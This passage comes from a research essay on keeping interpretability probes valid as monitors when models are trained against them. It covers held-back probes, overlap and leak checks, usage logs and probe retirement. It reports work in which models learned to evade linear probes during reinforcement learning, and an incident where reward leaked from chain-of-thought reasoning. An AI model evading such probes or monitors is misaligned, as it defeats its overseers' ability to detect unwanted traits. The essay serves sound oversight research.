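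The held-out probes still ranked toxic responses well above others in every run that used probes. In supervised training with one probe, the training probe's AUROC was 0.032 lower than without a penalty, compared with a difference of 0.010 for the held-out probes. This is consistent with training damaging the probe it optimised against more than the others. With ten probes, the two differences were about equal.

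Surprisingly, probes did worst after training that hadn't used them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference labels from a probe encourage the model to keep the features the probe reads. A simpler possible explanation is that the few responses still labeled toxic after training were borderline cases that are hard for any probe to rank, because the same text classifier supplied both the training labels and the test labels. Chance could also explain much of the gap. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 prompts, only 11 of the classifier-trained model's responses were toxic, so an AUROC of 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.07. Wehner and Fritz ran one seed and warn that their results are noisy.

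Wehner and Fritz conclude that a group of ten probes adds little if researchers can refit a probe after training. That makes sense for a monitor that has to detect toxicity, but not for measuring how training changed the model. They believe that fine-tuning lowered scores while keeping their order. If the same happened to the held-out probes, their average would have fallen as well, and a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the improvement.

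The held-out probes were also built in nearly the same way as the training probes. They used different fitting examples, but the same source of comments, prompt template, labelling classifier and layer. Wehner and Fritz take the low average cosine between the weight vectors of ten such probes, 0.25, as evidence of diversity, but probes fitted to 500 examples can differ widely in coordinates that barely affect their scores. The correlation between the probes' errors on the same texts would measure their independence better.

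The study also contains a small example of selection. To choose how to combine ten probes during supervised training, Wehner and Fritz tried three methods at four penalty strengths, and the toxicity rates ranged from 32 to 42%. If all 12 settings had been equally good, with independent errors, chance alone would have produced a lowest rate of about 30%, so the method they chose may have no real advantage.

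### A flat reading that shows very little

A forum report on preference training illustrates a different problem. Qwen3.6-27B was trained for 200 steps to prefer answers that scored low on a hallucination probe and a weak-reasoning probe. The AUROCs of the original probes stayed near 0.50 and 0.34, while the AUROC of a probe refitted at each checkpoint rose from 0.472 to 0.528. The report concludes that the model had learned something along a direction the original probes couldn't detect.

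The data don't support this. The original probes were already at or below chance on the test examples before training began, so their flat readings don't show what training did. The refit probe also started and ended near chance. The test would have needed roughly 850 examples of each kind for 0.528 to be two standard deviations above 0.5. The steady rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and were all tested on the same pairs.

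The report is more useful for its account of a loading error. In the first analysis, every checkpoint gave exactly the same scores because the loading code had silently ignored the fine-tuned weights. The error showed up in a comparison of the model's next-token scores with the starting model's, which differed by 0.000 before the repair and by up to 0.654 afterwards. Anyone who compares a frozen probe's scores across checkpoints should run that check first, and confirm before training starts that the probe works on the evaluation texts.

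### Who may see the scores

The following rules form a provisional protocol based on these results, and researchers have tested only parts of it. The protocol uses a working probe, which the training team may consult, and a held-back probe, which nobody consults until training is finished.

One person or team with no say over the training data, rewards or settings should keep the held-back probe. Before training starts, this keeper tests the probe and stores it with the other frozen items. The keeper runs the probe only after training has ended and the training team has named its final checkpoint in writing. If the study needs readings from earlier checkpoints, the keeper can compute them at the same time from saved copies.

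Holding back the probe takes a second person's time and storage for the checkpoints. A run can also go wrong in a way that only the held-back probe would have revealed, and the team will then spend compute on the rest of it. A lab that can't accept this risk can let the keeper stop a run when the score crosses a preset threshold. If the team then revises the run and continues, that counts as a use of the probe. Clinical trials use similar blinding, but no study seems to have compared blinded and unblinded probe experiments, so the case for it here rests on the selection arithmetic.

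### Building the held-back probe

The held-back probe needs its own pairs, with different templates, topics and sources, and preferably labels from a different judge. It also helps to elicit the behaviour in a different way, because two probes fitted to instructed lies may both respond to the instruction, and their agreement would then be little evidence that either one detects lying.

Before training, the researcher can estimate how independent the probes are by correlating their errors on texts with known labels. In the earlier example with 20 runs, a second probe with unrelated errors gave the true advantage of 0.11. If its errors had a 0.8 correlation with the first probe's, it would give about 0.19, and most of the benefit of using a second probe would be lost.

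The main drawback is the need for a second dataset, which roughly doubles the work of writing and checking pairs. Each held-back probe also gives only one clean reading. Once the team has seen that reading and begun to change the training, the probe no longer counts as held back, and the next round needs a new one. Wehner and Fritz tested part of this rule. Their held-out probes kept their ranking, but they shared too much with the training probes to show what fully separate data would add. A different kind of probe may also help. Wehner and Fritz cite work by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes that used attention or took the highest token score were harder to evade.

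### Checking for overlap and leaks

Before training, the team should search the fine-tuning data for the probe's prompts and completions, first for exact matches and then for long shared sequences of words. They can find reused templates by replacing names, numbers and topic words with blanks and searching again. These searches will miss paraphrases, so someone should also read the training examples most similar to each prompt-completion pair. The searches take little computing time, and the reading takes a few hours for a small set.

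If some template families were absent from the fine-tuning data, another check after training is to compare them with the families that were present. Suppose the dishonesty score falls by 1.2 on families that appeared in the data and by 0.3 on those that didn't. Then at most 0.3 of the fall is good evidence of a general change, and the other 0.9 probably comes from the overlap with the fine-tuning data.

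A probe's scores can also leak into training through errors in the code, and finding these leaks requires a different search. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such a leak for another signal that was meant to stay out of training. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, a technical error let the reward depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The error had affected two earlier models without anyone noticing.

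Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the leak. The leak affected 8% of samples, so the chance of missing it in 100 random samples is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier leak affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. For rare leaks, Redwood Research proposes altering the reasoning while keeping everything else the same and checking whether the reward changes. A team can test a probe in the same way, by replacing its stored scores with random numbers and confirming that the rewards, filters and choice of checkpoint stay the same.

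Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error would take a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such errors would take a couple of person-weeks. These are outside guesses about Anthropic's systems. The incident is good evidence that accidental leaks happen in well-funded labs, but nobody has measured how many leaks the proposed checks would prevent.

### Logging every use

Each time anyone runs the probe or sees a score, the log should record the date, the person, the probe's version, the checkpoint, the texts and any decision that followed. It has to include abandoned runs, because a reader can allow for the advantage of 0.19 in the earlier example only if they know that the team looked at 20 runs. Readers also need to know if a model passed a test on the third attempt.

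Software can record most uses of the probe automatically, so keeping a log takes little effort. It is harder to record informal uses, such as a colleague glancing at a graph and suggesting a lower learning rate. A log lets others estimate the bias and see when a probe is no longer independent of training, but it doesn't remove the bias.

### Retiring a probe

Researchers should stop using a probe as an independent evaluator once its score, direction or examples have influenced the model's weights through a loss, reward, label or filter. This applies to the affected run and to every model later trained from it. If they have only used the score to choose among runs, they can keep the probe, but they need fresh texts and a reading from the held-back probe before claiming an improvement.

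A probe that was never used in training may also need to be retired if it stops working. The team should set the conditions for retiring it in advance, such as a certain drop in AUROC on texts whose labels can't have changed, or a failure to detect a copy of the model deliberately trained to have the trait. Rotation alone isn't enough reason to retire a probe, because the frozen probes that Tsatsos tested still ranked texts well after rotation.

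Retiring a probe ends its series of readings, but the team can often replace them. If the team has kept the starting model, someone who hasn't seen the later results can fit a new probe to it and run that probe on all the saved checkpoints, producing a new series that covers the whole run. This requires another set of pairs and another pass through the checkpoints.

Researchers still mostly don't know how quickly a probe needs replacing. Nanda lists several of the relevant questions as open, including how much harder it is to break a probe without gradients and whether training against one probe also damages other interpretability tools. Training a model against one probe and measuring how much accuracy several others, built on increasingly different data, lose at each step could answer part of this.
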